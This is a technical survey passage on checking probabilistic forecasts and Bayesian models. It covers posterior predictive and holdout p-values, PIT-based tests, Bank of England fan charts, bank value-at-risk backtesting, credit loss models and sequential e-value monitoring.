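Here s² is the variance of the scaled statistic √n T, and Ω is the part of that variance that parameter estimation can account for. If Ω = 0, the p-value is uniform. For the sample mean, Ω = s² and the p-value is always 0.5. The sample median of N(θ, 1) data has s² = π/2 and Ω = 1, so τ² = 0.22, and the p-value falls below 5% in only about 0.02% of samples. The median minus the mean has Ω = 0, so checking that difference instead gives a uniform p-value.

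The parametric bootstrap is also conservative if the analyst doesn't refit the model to each simulated series. Drawing θ from the posterior instead of fixing it at the estimate makes the check even more conservative, because it adds spread to the replications.

The loss of power can be severe in small samples. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, consider normal data with mean 0 and unknown variance, and use the absolute sample mean to detect a nonzero mean. Suppose four observations have mean 10 and standard deviation 1. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0004, but the posterior predictive p-value, with the usual noninformative prior, is about 0.12. With four observations, the posterior predictive p-value cannot fall below 0.116, because a sample mean far from 0 also inflates the estimated variance, which makes large replicated means more likely.

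### Is a p-value stuck at 0.5 a fault?

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, defends the result for the normal mean. In his example, a single observation follows N(θ, 1), the prior on θ is N(0, 100²), and the observed value is 500. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. The prior made such a value very unlikely, but the posterior is centred at 499.95, which is a good inference. The fitted model reproduces the mean, so Gelman sees no reason for the check to signal a problem.

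On this view, a p-value of 0.4 is a direct probability statement: if the model is right, there is a 40% chance that T would be larger in a repetition of the study. The check is meant to find important ways in which the fitted model fails to resemble the data, rather than to reject false models at a fixed rate. Gelman assumes that all models are false and would be rejected with enough data. In the later *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) calls the p-value's non-uniform distribution an advantage rather than a flaw.

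Robins and colleagues reply that a p-value is useful only if the analyst knows its distribution under a correct model. They compare it to a temperature of 30 degrees, which could mean swimming or skiing weather depending on the scale. For the median above, a p-value of 0.2 is as surprising as an ordinary p-value of about 0.04, but an analyst can't tell this from the 0.2 alone.

Gelman also describes a case in which the check does not work by any standard. Only 10 of 1,000 intended observations are available, so the analyst simulates the other 990 from the model and tests the skewness of the full set. The simulated values so outnumber the real ones that the model passes even if the 10 real values are clearly skewed. Gelman therefore advises against discrepancies that depend heavily on unobserved quantities. The same caution applies to time-series models with many unobserved states, such as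 a hidden volatility for each day.

The defence is persuasive for an analyst who wants to know whether a fitted model reproduces a given feature. It does not justify treating a p-value of 0.3 as evidence that the model is correct, since the model may be almost certain to match the chosen statistic even if it is wrong.

### Partial, calibrated and holdout checks

Bayarri and Berger remove the statistic's contribution from the posterior before using it in the check. Their partial posterior is proportional to

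p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(T(y) | θ).

Dividing by the density of T leaves only the information about θ in the rest of the data. In the example with four observations, the variance estimate then depends only on the spread around the sample mean, and the partial p-value equals the t-test p-value. Robins and colleagues proved that partial p-values are uniform in large samples and give more power than posterior predictive p-values. However, the density of T is often hard to compute, and each new statistic requires its own partial posterior.

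Calibration corrects the p-value of a posterior predictive check without changing the check itself. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, observe that these p-values are far from uniform, which makes them hard to interpret and compare. To calibrate one, the analyst simulates many data sets from the prior predictive distribution, computes the posterior predictive p-value for each, and finds how often these values are at least as small as the observed one. This requires a new posterior for every simulated data set. It also makes the test depend on the prior again, as in Gelman's example, where the calibrated p-value is 0.0000003.

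A p-value can be uniform without being informative. Suppose we draw a single θ* from the posterior and test the data against N(θ*, σ²). If θ came from the prior, then θ* and θ have the same distribution given the data, so the PIT values at θ* are exactly independent and uniform under a correct model. But with a flat prior, ȳ − θ* follows N(0, σ²/n) whatever the data are. A 5% test of the mean then rejects 5% of the time even for a wrong model, only because of the random draw. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025), by Covington and Miller, uses the same uniformity but combines the tests from many draws, which makes the result less random.

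In a holdout check, the analyst computes the posterior from one part of the data and compares replications with the other part. For the normal mean, let the parts have n_1 and n_2 observations and means ȳ_1 and ȳ_2. The replicated mean follows N(ȳ_1, σ²/n_1 + σ²/n_2), and under a correct model ȳ_2 − ȳ_1 has exactly this variance, so the p-value is uniform. If σ = 1, each part has 100 observations and the true mean rises by 0.5 from the first part to the second, the expected difference is 3.5 standard deviations. The posterior predictive check of the overall mean would still give a p-value of 0.5.

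Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, proved that holdout p-values are uniform in large samples for a broad class of statistics. In their example, a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients overfitted under a wide prior on the coefficients. The holdout check rejected the model, but the posterior predictive check did not, because an overfitted model closely matches the data it was fitted to. They also showed that calibrating the posterior predictive p-value does not necessarily restore its power. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same check and a version that combines several splits.

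A holdout check bases the posterior on less data, which can reduce the check's power. The proofs also assume independent observations. In a time series, the natural holdout is the end of the sample, and each replication has to continue from the last observed values before it.

### Sequential checks

A sequential check uses every observation for both purposes, but in the right order. Before each period, the analyst computes

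p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t-1)) = ∫ p(y_t | θ, y_1, …, y_(t-1)) p(θ | y_1, …, y_(t-1)) dθ,

finds the PIT value of y_t, and only then updates the posterior with y_t. This is the Bayesian version of Dawid's prequential approach.

If θ came from the prior, the Bayesian forecast is the true conditional distribution given the past, so by Rosenblatt's theorem the PIT values are exactly independent and uniform. For a fixed θ, this generally holds only approximately, and the approximation is best once there is enough past data to determine θ well. With a vague prior, the earliest forecasts are extremely wide, so analysts usually start checking after a training period.

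The slowest step is computing a new posterior for every period. In *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) speed this up with importance sampling, which reweights draws from an earlier posterior instead of refitting the model each time.

### Leaving out one observation or the whole future

In leave-one-out checks, the forecast of y_t uses every other observation, including later ones. Leave-future-out checks use only y_1, …, y_(t-1), as in the sequential check. For independent observations, leaving out one point wastes little data and avoids testing an observation against a posterior it helped form. But in a dependent series, the later observations contain information about y_t.

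Take the autoregression y_t = 0.5 y_(t-1) + e_t with known parameters. The leave-future-out forecast is N(0.5 y_(t-1), 1). The leave-one-out forecast is

N(0.4(y_(t-1) + y_(t+1)), 0.8),

because y_(t+1) partly reveals y_t. With a coefficient of 0.9, the leave-one-out variance would be only 0.55. Bürkner and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out estimates of accuracy too optimistic when the task is to predict the future. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes the task they measure as interpolation, which is the right one for filling a gap in a record.

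The leave-one-out PIT values are also dependent even when the model is correct. The error of the forecast above is (e_t − 0.5 e_(t+1))/1.25, and the next error contains e_(t+1) with the opposite sign, so the normal scores have a lag-one autocorrelation of −0.4. With 100 observations, a correlogram would wrongly reject the model. A 5% test that the scores have mean zero would almost never reject it, because their average has a fifth of the variance it would have under independence.

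### Why standard bands are too wide for leave-one-out values

Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, study a kind of dependence that remains even when the observations are independent. Each observation helps to form the forecasts of all the others. For N(θ, 1) data with a flat prior, the leave-one-out forecast of y_i is normal, centred on the mean of the other observations, with variance 1 + 1/(n − 1). The normal score is

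z_i = √(n/(n − 1)) (y_i − ȳ).

Each score is exactly standard normal, so each PIT value is exactly uniform. But the scores add up to zero in every sample, so they are not independent.

*Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, by Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, proposes bands for checking whether probability integral transform (PIT) values are uniform. Analysts also apply these bands to leave-one-out PIT values. If n PIT values are independent and uniform, the number at or below z is binomial with parameters n and z, which gives an interval for their empirical distribution function at each z. To make the intervals hold jointly, the analyst simulates many uniform samples and widens all the intervals until 95% of the simulated curves stay inside everywhere. A faster method computes the adjustment without simulation.

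Leave-one-out curves vary less than these simulated ones. In large samples from the normal example, the scaled leave-one-out curve has variance 0.091 at the median, the same as for fitted in-sample values, while the simulated curves have variance 0.25. The simulated bands are therefore about 1.7 times too wide at the median, so the check rejects too seldom.

Tesso and Vehtari show that the dependence strengthens as the effective number of parameters grows relative to the sample size, and conclude that it vanishes in large samples. The correlation between any two values does shrink in proportion to 1/n, but the number of pairs grows with n², so the combined effect on the curve need not vanish. In the normal example, the scores sum to zero however large n is.

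### Combining pointwise tests

Tesso and Vehtari propose tests that compute a p-value for each of the n points and then combine them:

- POT-C sorts the PIT values. Under independence, the i-th smallest follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i, which gives its two-sided p-value.
- PRIT-C does the same with binomial counts, for PIT values computed as ranks among simulated draws.
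- PIET-C transforms each PIT value to another distribution and tests it there. The transformation cancels out, leaving the p-value 2 min(u_i, 1 − u_i), so the test responds mainly to outcomes in the tails.

Like PITOS, the tests combine these p-values by Cauchy averaging, which converts each p_i to tan((0.5 − p_i)π) and averages the results. If one of 100 p-values is 0.0001 and the others are 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.01. If ten of them are 0.0001, it is about 0.001. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that dependence between the p-values hardly changes the probability of a very large average. Tesso and Vehtari found slightly more power when they set the terms with p-values above 0.5 to zero.

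The table shows the size of each test, meaning how often it rejected an adequate model at the 5% level, in 5,000 simulations per setting. The data came in 50 groups, and the model combined group effects with a flexible curve built from k components.

| Components and observations | PIET-C | POT-C | PRIT-C | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 48, 500 observations | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
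| k = 6, 500 observations | 5.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| k = 12, 250 observations | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| k = 12, 750 observations | 5.2% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

Only PIET-C's rejection rate stayed close to 5% throughout. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still rejected too rarely with 750 observations, as one would expect if the effect on the curve persists. Covington and Miller's method rejected too often, between 6% and 11% of the time.

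To compare the tests' power, Tesso and Vehtari simulated 250 observations in 50 groups and fitted normal models to data with other shapes. When the data had heavy tails, PIET-C had much higher power than the other methods, and POT-C performed about as well as Covington and Miller's method. Both new tests were substantially more powerful than Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Anderson–Darling. They also performed well with skewed data. When the data had lighter tails than the model, every method performed poorly, and the power of the new tests fell to zero. For counts that varied more than the model allowed, the new tests generally performed better than Covington and Miller's method, though PIET-C had no advantage in the binomial case.

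These simulations did not include the bands of Säilynoja and colleagues, which Tesso and Vehtari compare with their own method only in plots. In one plot, a sample of 200 dependent PIT values stays inside the 95% bands, while POT-C signals a problem. They conclude that their graphical method is more sensitive. This is plausible because the bands are too wide, but a single sample cannot show how much power the method gains or how often it gives false alarms.

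Time series need more care than Tesso and Vehtari suggest when they present the tests as suitable for dependent uniform values in general. POT-C is conservative for leave-one-out values because their dependence makes the sorted values vary less than the beta distributions imply. Positive autocorrelation makes them vary more. For the correct two-step forecasts in the previous section, the median PIT value has about 1.5 times the variance it would have under independence, so POT-C can reject too often. PIET-C is safer there because its individual p-values remain valid under any dependence. One-step leave-future-out values avoid the problem because they are independent or nearly so under a correct model, so the ordinary bands apply.

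## What the checks found in economic forecasts and bank risk models

Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked American economists to assign probabilities to several ranges of inflation. Diebold, Tay and Wallis (1999), in *Evaluating density forecasts of inflation*, treated the average answer as a density forecast and examined its PIT values with histograms and correlograms. The economists had overestimated the probability of a large fall in inflation and, in later years, of a large surprise in either direction. The surprises were also autocorrelated, which means forecasters were slow to adapt to changes in inflation. Rossi and Sekhposyan later tested surveys up to 2011 and found that the current-year distributions were still too wide.

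### The Bank of England's fan charts

In 1996 the Bank of England began to publish its inflation forecasts as fan charts, red bands that widen with the horizon. Each forecast is a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the halves of two normal distributions at the most likely value m. With standard deviations σ_1 below m and σ_2 above it, the PIT of an outcome y below m is

2σ_1/(σ_1 + σ_2) × Φ((y − m)/σ_1).

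If σ_2 is larger than σ_1, the Bank sees more risk of high inflation than of low.

The first evaluation, Wallis's *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, found that the Bank of England's fan charts widened too quickly and gave too much probability to high inflation. Wallis's *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (2004) extended the sample to 22 year-ahead forecasts. These were unbiased on average, but 15 of the 22 outcomes fell in the central half of the forecast distribution, where 11 were expected. Forecasts for the current quarter did better, with 16 of 26 outcomes in the central half and almost no autocorrelation. Clements's *Evaluating the Bank of England Density Forecasts of Inflation* (2004) also checked the forecast probabilities of the inflation ranges that mattered most for the Bank's target.

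Fifteen out of 22 is weak evidence, because a correct forecaster would get a split at least this uneven 13% of the time even if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes were not independent, because each year-ahead forecast spans five quarters of news and shares four of them with the next forecast. Wallis found a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.53 in the PIT values. If each quarter's news matters equally, the 22 forecasts contain about as much evidence on the centre of the distribution as four or five independent ones, and about as much on its width as six or seven.

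In *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, Mitchell and Hall (2005) tested 42 year-ahead forecasts from the Bank of England and 42 from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a London research institute. They applied Berkowitz's likelihood ratio test to the mean and variance of the normal scores, without the autocorrelation term. The p-value was 0.003 for the Bank and below 0.001 for NIESR.

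These p-values still assume that the scores are independent. If each quarter brings the same amount of news, the overlap between forecasts multiplies the variance of the scores' average by 5 and the variance of their sample variance by about 3.4. Dividing the Bank's test statistic of 11.8 by these factors gives a p-value between about 0.2 and 0.3, so the test no longer rejects the Bank's forecasts. NIESR's statistic of 36 remains significant at the 5% level after the same correction.

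NIESR's error arose because it set the width of its distributions from its own past forecast errors and, until 2002, included errors back to 1982, when inflation was much more volatile. When Mitchell and Hall recomputed the width each quarter from the latest 20 quarters of errors, using only data available at the time, the p-value rose to 0.44.

Mitchell and Hall concluded that the recalibrated NIESR forecasts were better than the Bank's. But their own log scores were higher, and so better, for the Bank's forecasts, averaging −0.83 against −1.21 for the recalibrated ones. NIESR's point forecasts were also less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 0.83 percentage points against the Bank's 0.53. Recalibration matched the stated uncertainty to those larger errors, so the forecasts passed the PIT test without becoming more informative. Mitchell and Hall also found that replacing the Bank's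 skewed distributions with symmetric ones made no significant difference to accuracy.

The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), a staff study, reached a milder conclusion. (The MPC is the committee that sets interest rates.) At the longest horizon, about two years, 18 of 22 inflation outcomes fell in the central half of the forecast distribution. Both the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a version of Berkowitz's test that allowed for overlapping forecast periods rejected the forecasts. The study still found no compelling evidence that the charts should have been narrower, because a real risk, such as a price shock that unsettles people's expectations of inflation, may not materialise in six years.

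The Bank adjusted its charts in response to the forecast record. It bases their width partly on the last ten years of errors, so the inflation charts narrowed by almost half between 1998 and 2005 as inflation became more stable. At short horizons, the output growth charts were too narrow rather than too wide. Twelve of 29 outcomes for the current quarter fell around or above the 98th percentile, mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures, and the Bank widened those charts in response.

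The inflation surge of 2021 and 2022 supports the staff's caution about judging width from a calm period. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended abandoning fan charts, mainly because the Bank could convey most of the same information to the public more directly.

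### Normal forecasts from many models

Forecasters who use statistical models often assume normal errors. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, tested this assumption on US data from 1959 to 2010. They fitted 31 models for output growth and 31 for inflation. Each model used the variable's own past values and one other predictor, such as an interest rate or the money supply. They re-estimated every model each quarter on the latest 40 quarters of data. The table shows how many of the 31 models passed each of three tests at the 5% level. The last column is Berkowitz's test of the mean and variance.

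| Forecast | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling | Berkowitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth, one quarter ahead | 30 | 13 | 2 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Output growth, one year ahead | 31 | 29 | 31 |
| Inflation, one year ahead | 30 | 24 | 26 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected almost none of the models. Rossi and Sekhposyan attribute the Anderson–Darling test's different results to its greater power, especially in the tails. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts, the squared deviations of the PIT values from their average were also autocorrelated in 27 of the 31 inflation models, which suggests that the models missed changes in volatility. Clark (2011) had already addressed this problem by letting the error variance change over time.

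Rossi and Sekhposyan conclude that normal distributions suit year-ahead forecasts better than one-quarter-ahead forecasts, but the lower power of the year-ahead tests could explain much of the difference. They split the year-ahead PIT values into four subseries to avoid overlap, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects only if the largest gap exceeds about 0.25, compared with roughly 0.11 for the one-quarter forecasts.

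Combinations of the models did best. A simple average of the forecast distributions passed every test for output growth a year ahead. Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models better supported by the data, passed them all for inflation one quarter ahead. Rossi and Sekhposyan read this as support for normality in combined forecasts, but an average of normal distributions with different means is not normal. Its variance is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their means, so combining widens the forecast when the models disagree. The extra width may compensate for parameter uncertainty, which the single-predictor models ignore.

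The pandemic would have been a severe test for all these forecasts. In the second quarter of 2020, US output fell at an annual rate of roughly 30%. Under a normal forecast centred on 2% growth with a standard deviation of 3 points, that outcome has a normal score of about −10. Adding one such score to 159 that match a standard normal distribution exactly raises Berkowitz's statistic from 0 to about 22, above its critical value of 7.81. The same addition moves the largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test by at most 0.006 and raises the Anderson–Darling statistic by about 0.3, against a critical value of 2.5. Whether a model passes can therefore depend on one quarter and on the choice of test. Evaluators should report results with and without the pandemic, since excluding it tests the forecasts only in ordinary times.

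### Why supervisors count exceptions

Bank supervisors, whose concern is narrower than a forecaster's, check whether large losses occur more often than a bank's model implies. They do this by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the bank's value at risk (VaR). The count uses only two numbers a day, the loss and the VaR, and works for any model. Under the rules of the 1990s, a bank had to hold capital of at least three times its average VaR, and the multiple rose with the number of exceptions, reaching four at ten or more.

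If a 1% VaR is correct, the expected number of exceptions (losses beyond the VaR) in a year of 250 trading days is 2.5. A test at the 5% level can reject the model for having too many exceptions only if there are six or more. If the true rate is 2%, that happens in 38% of years. Detecting the error with 80% probability takes about 800 trading days, or more than three years. An overly cautious VaR is even harder to detect. A correct model has no exceptions in 8% of years, so a single year cannot show at the 5% level that VaR is too high.

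The 247 or so days without an exception also contain evidence. Suppose the forecast is normal but its standard deviation is too small, so that exceptions occur at twice the stated rate. The true standard deviation is then 13% larger than forecast. A one-sided test of the variance of all 250 normal scores detects this in 88% of years. The gain depends on the error changing the variance, which heavier tails alone may not do.

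*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) examined the daily trading results and VaR forecasts of six large American banks between 1998 and 2000. VaR was generally too high, so exceptions were rare, but those that occurred were large and clustered, especially during the market turmoil of late 1998. A simple GARCH model of each bank's past trading results followed changes in volatility better than the bank's own, far more detailed model, and achieved similar protection with a lower average VaR. A supervisor who only counted exceptions would have had little reason to object, because the count does not measure excessive caution or clustering.

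The international rules that supervisors finalised in 2019 still use exception counts. The rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, but a trading desk can still use its own model if it has at most 12 exceptions to its 1% VaR and at most 30 to its 2.5% VaR in a year. A desk whose losses exceed the 1% VaR on 3% of days, instead of the intended 1%, stays within the first limit in about 96% of years.

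### Ten years of credit losses

Models of loan portfolios are harder to test because they usually forecast a year ahead, and a bank may have only ten annual losses on record. Frerichs and Löffler, in *Evaluating credit risk models using loss density forecasts* (2003), examined whether so few observations could reveal a wrong model. If the model is correct, 90% of ten-year records contain no loss above the 1% VaR, so counting such losses is nearly useless as a test.

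In their model, borrower i defaults if

w Z + √(1 − w²) ε_i < Φ⁻¹(p).

Here p is the default probability, Z is a standard normal factor that represents the economy, and ε_i is a shock specific to borrower i. The correlation between any two borrowers' asset values is w². Banks were unsure of this number. Industry practice was near 20%, but many estimates were below 5%. Higher correlation makes years with many defaults more likely. With 10,000 borrowers and p = 1%, the expected number of defaults is 100 a year at any correlation, but the number exceeded in only 1% of years rises from 321 at a correlation of 5% to 753 at 20%.

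Frerichs and Löffler simulated ten-year records with a true correlation of 5% and applied Berkowitz's test of the mean and variance at the 10% level. The test rejected an assumed correlation of 20% in 97% of cases. The rejection rate was 74% with five years of data and 92% with only 1,000 borrowers.

A short calculation explains this power. In a very large portfolio, the default rate d depends only on Z, and Φ⁻¹(d) is normal with mean Φ⁻¹(p)/√(1 − w²) and standard deviation w/√(1 − w²). The standard deviation is 0.23 at a correlation of 5% and 0.50 at 20%. Under the wrong model, which assumes 20%, the normal scores therefore have mean 0.43 and standard deviation 0.46, instead of 0 and 1. The model predicts very good and very bad years that do not appear in the record. Ten such scores give a test statistic of around 9.5, about twice the 10% critical value of 4.6.

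Smaller errors are harder to detect. The test rejected a correlation of 10% in only 43% of cases, and it rejected a correct model in 12% of cases instead of the intended 10%. Power against a correlation of 20% fell to 68% when the portfolio's value depended on rating changes and on how much the bank recovered after a default. When the model ignored autocorrelation in the economic factor, a version of the test that included autocorrelation detected the error in 38% of cases.

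Splitting the portfolio can reveal errors that don't show up in total losses. In one simulation, half the borrowers had a correlation of 2% and the other half 9%, while the model assumed 5% for all. Total losses looked almost exactly as forecast, and a test based on them rejected the model in 12% of cases. Testing the two halves jointly raised this to 96%. To choose such a split, a bank would need to suspect the difference beforehand, because randomly chosen subportfolios almost never separate the two groups.

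Frerichs and Löffler defend using the whole distribution by arguing that errors in the tail usually come with errors elsewhere. This holds in their model, where one parameter governs both good and bad years. Ten annual losses cannot show whether it also holds for a real portfolio in a crisis unlike any of those years.

### Testing only the tail

With daily data, a supervisor can test the tail directly. Berkowitz's tail test keeps the size of each large loss but records every other day only as "not in the tail". Let c be the threshold for the normal scores of returns, such as −1.645 for the lowest 5%, and let N be the number of days with z_t ≥ c. The log-likelihood is

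log L(μ, σ) = Σ [log φ((z_t − μ)/σ) − log σ] + N log[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)],

where φ is the standard normal density and the sum covers only days with z_t < c. The test statistic is twice the gap between the highest value of this function and its value at μ = 0, σ = 1. It has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom under a correct model.

In the earlier example, a bank forecasts N(0, 1) when returns follow a t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom. The number of returns below the forecast's 5% quantile looks about right, but those returns average −2.28 instead of the −2.06 the forecast implies, a difference of about two standard errors over a year. Unlike the count, the tail test uses this difference.

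Ignoring the centre also discards information. When the forecast's standard deviation is too small, as in the example with 2% exceptions, the tail test needs about two and a half times as many days as the full-range test of mean and variance. It therefore complements the full-range test rather than replacing it.

American supervisors can run such tests because, since 2013, large trading banks have had to report daily PIT values. Gordy and McNeil (2020), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, developed a family of tests for these data. For the lower tail of returns, each test averages

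W_t = ∫ 1{u_t ≤ r} w(r) dr

over the sample. The weight function w states how much the supervisor cares about each probability level r. Putting all the weight at r = 0.01 gives the exception count. Under a correct model, the mean and variance of W_t follow from the uniform distribution, so a comparison of the average with its expected value needs no simulation. Other versions use several weight functions at once or test for dependence over time.

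The choice of weights can strongly affect the test result. In the t example, the average of W_t over 250 days should exceed its expected value under a correct model by 0.7 standard errors for the exception count and by 1.2 with equal weight on all levels below 1%. With equal weight on all levels below 5%, the difference is only 0.1, because the shortage of moderate losses offsets the excess of extreme ones. Gordy and McNeil applied their tests to ten bank trading portfolios, and for some of them the result depended materially on the weights. A supervisor should therefore fix the weights before seeing the data.

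### Tail calibration

These tests examine a tail of fixed probability. Allen, Koh, Segers and Ziegel (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define what it means for forecasts to be right about ever more extreme outcomes. For an outcome above a high threshold c, compute its PIT value within the part of the forecast distribution beyond c:

[F_t(y_t) − F_t(c)] / [1 − F_t(c)].

Tail calibration is defined by a ratio. The numerator is the probability that an outcome exceeds c and that this value is at most r, and the denominator is the average forecast probability of exceeding c. The forecasts are tail calibrated if, for every r between 0 and 1, the ratio approaches r as c rises towards the largest possible outcome.

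At r = 1, the ratio compares how often extreme outcomes occur with their predicted frequency. Smaller values of r also account for the severity of those outcomes. An analyst can plot frequency and severity separately to see whether a bank underestimated the number of large losses or their size.

In the t example, the frequency ratio for losses grows without limit as the threshold rises, so no normal forecast of such returns is tail calibrated.

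Uniform PIT values do not guarantee tail calibration either. In the earlier example of the unfocused forecaster, outcomes above 4 occur 0.23% of the time, but the forecasts give them an average probability of 0.55%. The ratio of observed frequency to forecast probability falls towards zero at higher thresholds.

Estimating these ratios requires long records or many similar series. Allen, Koh, Segers and Ziegel applied their methods to European rainfall forecasts, which cover many locations. A single trading desk, by contrast, should have a loss beyond its 0.1% quantile only about once in four years.

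## Monitoring forecasts in real time and recalibrating them

Central banks and bank supervisors check a model's record every month or every day and want to react as soon as it deteriorates. The tests described so far assume that the analyst fixed the sample in advance, so their error rates no longer hold when someone repeats them as data arrive. Tests based on e-values don't require a sample fixed in advance. After a rejection, one option is to correct the forecasts using their own past PIT values.

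### How repeated testing inflates false alarms

Suppose an analyst tests every month, at the 5% level, whether all the normal scores so far have mean zero. If the forecasts are correct, each test has a 5% chance of rejecting, but the chance that at least one has rejected is about 19% after 10 months, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. If the monitoring never ends, a false rejection is certain.

Waiting until the end of a planned period avoids this problem, but by then errors in opposite directions may have cancelled. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) give the example of a forecaster who plans to check a new weather model after one year. If she notices a bias halfway through and tests for it then, the p-value is invalid because she decided to run the test after seeing the data.

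### Betting against a forecast

An analyst can instead bet against the forecasts. They start with one unit of money and choose a density q_t on [0, 1] before each outcome. When the PIT value u_t arrives, their money is multiplied by q_t(u_t). If the forecast is correct, u_t is uniform whatever happened before, so the expected multiplier is the integral of q_t, which is 1. The bet is therefore fair, and large winnings are evidence against the forecasts. Each multiplier and the product of all the multipliers so far are e-values, which are non-negative quantities whose expectation is at most 1 under the hypothesis being tested. The analyst rejects the forecasts at the 5% level when the product reaches 20.

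An analyst who suspects that the forecasts are too narrow might bet on the U-shaped Beta(0.5, 0.5) density,

q(u) = 1/(π √(u(1 − u))).

This equals about 3.2 at u = 0.01 and 0.64 at u = 0.5. Starting from 1, an outcome at the forecast's 1st percentile raises the running product to 3.2, and an outcome at the median then reduces it to about 2.0. Three outcomes in a row at the 1st percentile would raise it from 1 to 33, enough to reject.

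If the forecast is N(0, 1) and the truth is N(0, 4), the logarithm of the product grows by 0.71 per forecast on average. Since log 20 is 3.0, the product typically reaches 20 after about five forecasts. If the forecast is correct, the logarithm falls by 0.14 per forecast on average, so the product typically shrinks by about 13% each time.

The density may also depend on the past. In the running example, the forecast is always N(0, 4/3) and the PIT values are uniform but dependent, so no fixed density can be expected to make money. An analyst who knows the dependence can bet on high values after a high outcome and on low values after a low one. With the best such bets, the logarithm of the product grows by 0.144 per observation on average, and the product reaches 20 after about 21 observations.

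### Proof of the error guarantee

Let M_t be the product after t forecasts, with M_0 = 1. The guarantee, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, is that a correct sequence of forecasts has at most a 5% chance of ever producing a product of 20 or more:

1. Given the past, the expected value of M_t is M_(t-1) × ∫ q_t(u) du = M_(t-1). The expected product is therefore 1 after any number of forecasts.
2. Suppose the analyst stops betting once the product reaches 20. This is the same as choosing q_t = 1 from then on, so the expected final amount after T forecasts is still 1.
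3. The final amount is never negative, and it is at least 20 if the product reached 20 by time T. Hence 1 ≥ 20 × P(the product reaches 20 by time T).
4. The probability is therefore at most 1/20 for every T, however large.

The analyst can check the test result after every outcome, stop at any time, or continue past the planned end. As in Rossi and Sekhposyan's tests, the hypothesis is about the forecasts as issued, so errors in estimating the model's parameters can lead to rejection.

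### Learning the betting density

The guarantee holds for any density chosen in advance, but a poor choice gives little power. Arnold and colleagues learn the density from earlier PIT values. One version fits a beta distribution by maximum likelihood, an approach Abraham Wald proposed for sequential tests in 1947. Beta densities can slope up, slope down, form a U or have a hump, which covers the usual effects of bias and wrong spread. The other version uses a kernel density estimate, which can take more complicated shapes but needs more data. In both versions, the analyst places no bets on the first ten forecasts. The kernel estimate can be zero where no PIT values have fallen, and a later value there would wipe out the analyst's money, so Arnold and colleagues mix in a little of the uniform density.

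Forecasts h steps ahead need an adjustment because their PIT values overlap. Arnold and colleagues split the values into h subsequences, bet on each separately and average the h products. At a fixed date, this average is a valid e-value. But an analyst cannot reject as soon as it reaches 20, because outcomes observed after a forecast is issued may already show that its bet is likely to win. The analyst can wait for the h − 1 open bets to settle before judging the average. Alternatively, the analyst can average the highest value each product has reached and raise the threshold from 20 to 20 × 2.718 × log h, which is about 38 for two-step forecasts and 135 for twelve-step ones.

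To measure power, Arnold and colleagues simulated 360 forecasts with errors in the mean and the variance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected bias more often than their tests did, but wrong variances less often. Their tests were competitive only when they could reject at any time during the sample, and rejected less often than the fixed-sample tests when they used just the final product. Because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is weak at detecting errors in variance, the comparison doesn't show how much power an analyst would lose by using their tests instead of a stronger one, such as Berkowitz's.

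### Forecasts for German weather stations

Arnold and colleagues monitored forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall made one to three days ahead for 22 German weather stations. They had already corrected the forecasts statistically using data up to 2008. They used the first year of the evaluation period to learn a betting density and then bet until March 2014.

At Schwerin, the histogram for one-day wind forecasts looked close to uniform. The product exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011 but finished near zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias reversed after 2011. The product then fell because the learned density still predicted the old bias. A falling product can therefore mean that the forecasts have become wrong in a new way.

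At Helgoland, the product for one-day temperature forecasts rose in the first half of each year but not in the second. The forecasts were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated afterwards. The statistical correction used separate parameters for April to September and October to March, and these periods did not match this pattern.

Allen and colleagues use the same approach to monitor multivariate rank histograms, with wind speed forecasts over Europe as their example. An analyst who monitors several features of a forecast can average the e-values for those features, because the average is also an e-value.

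### Inflation forecasts in three economies

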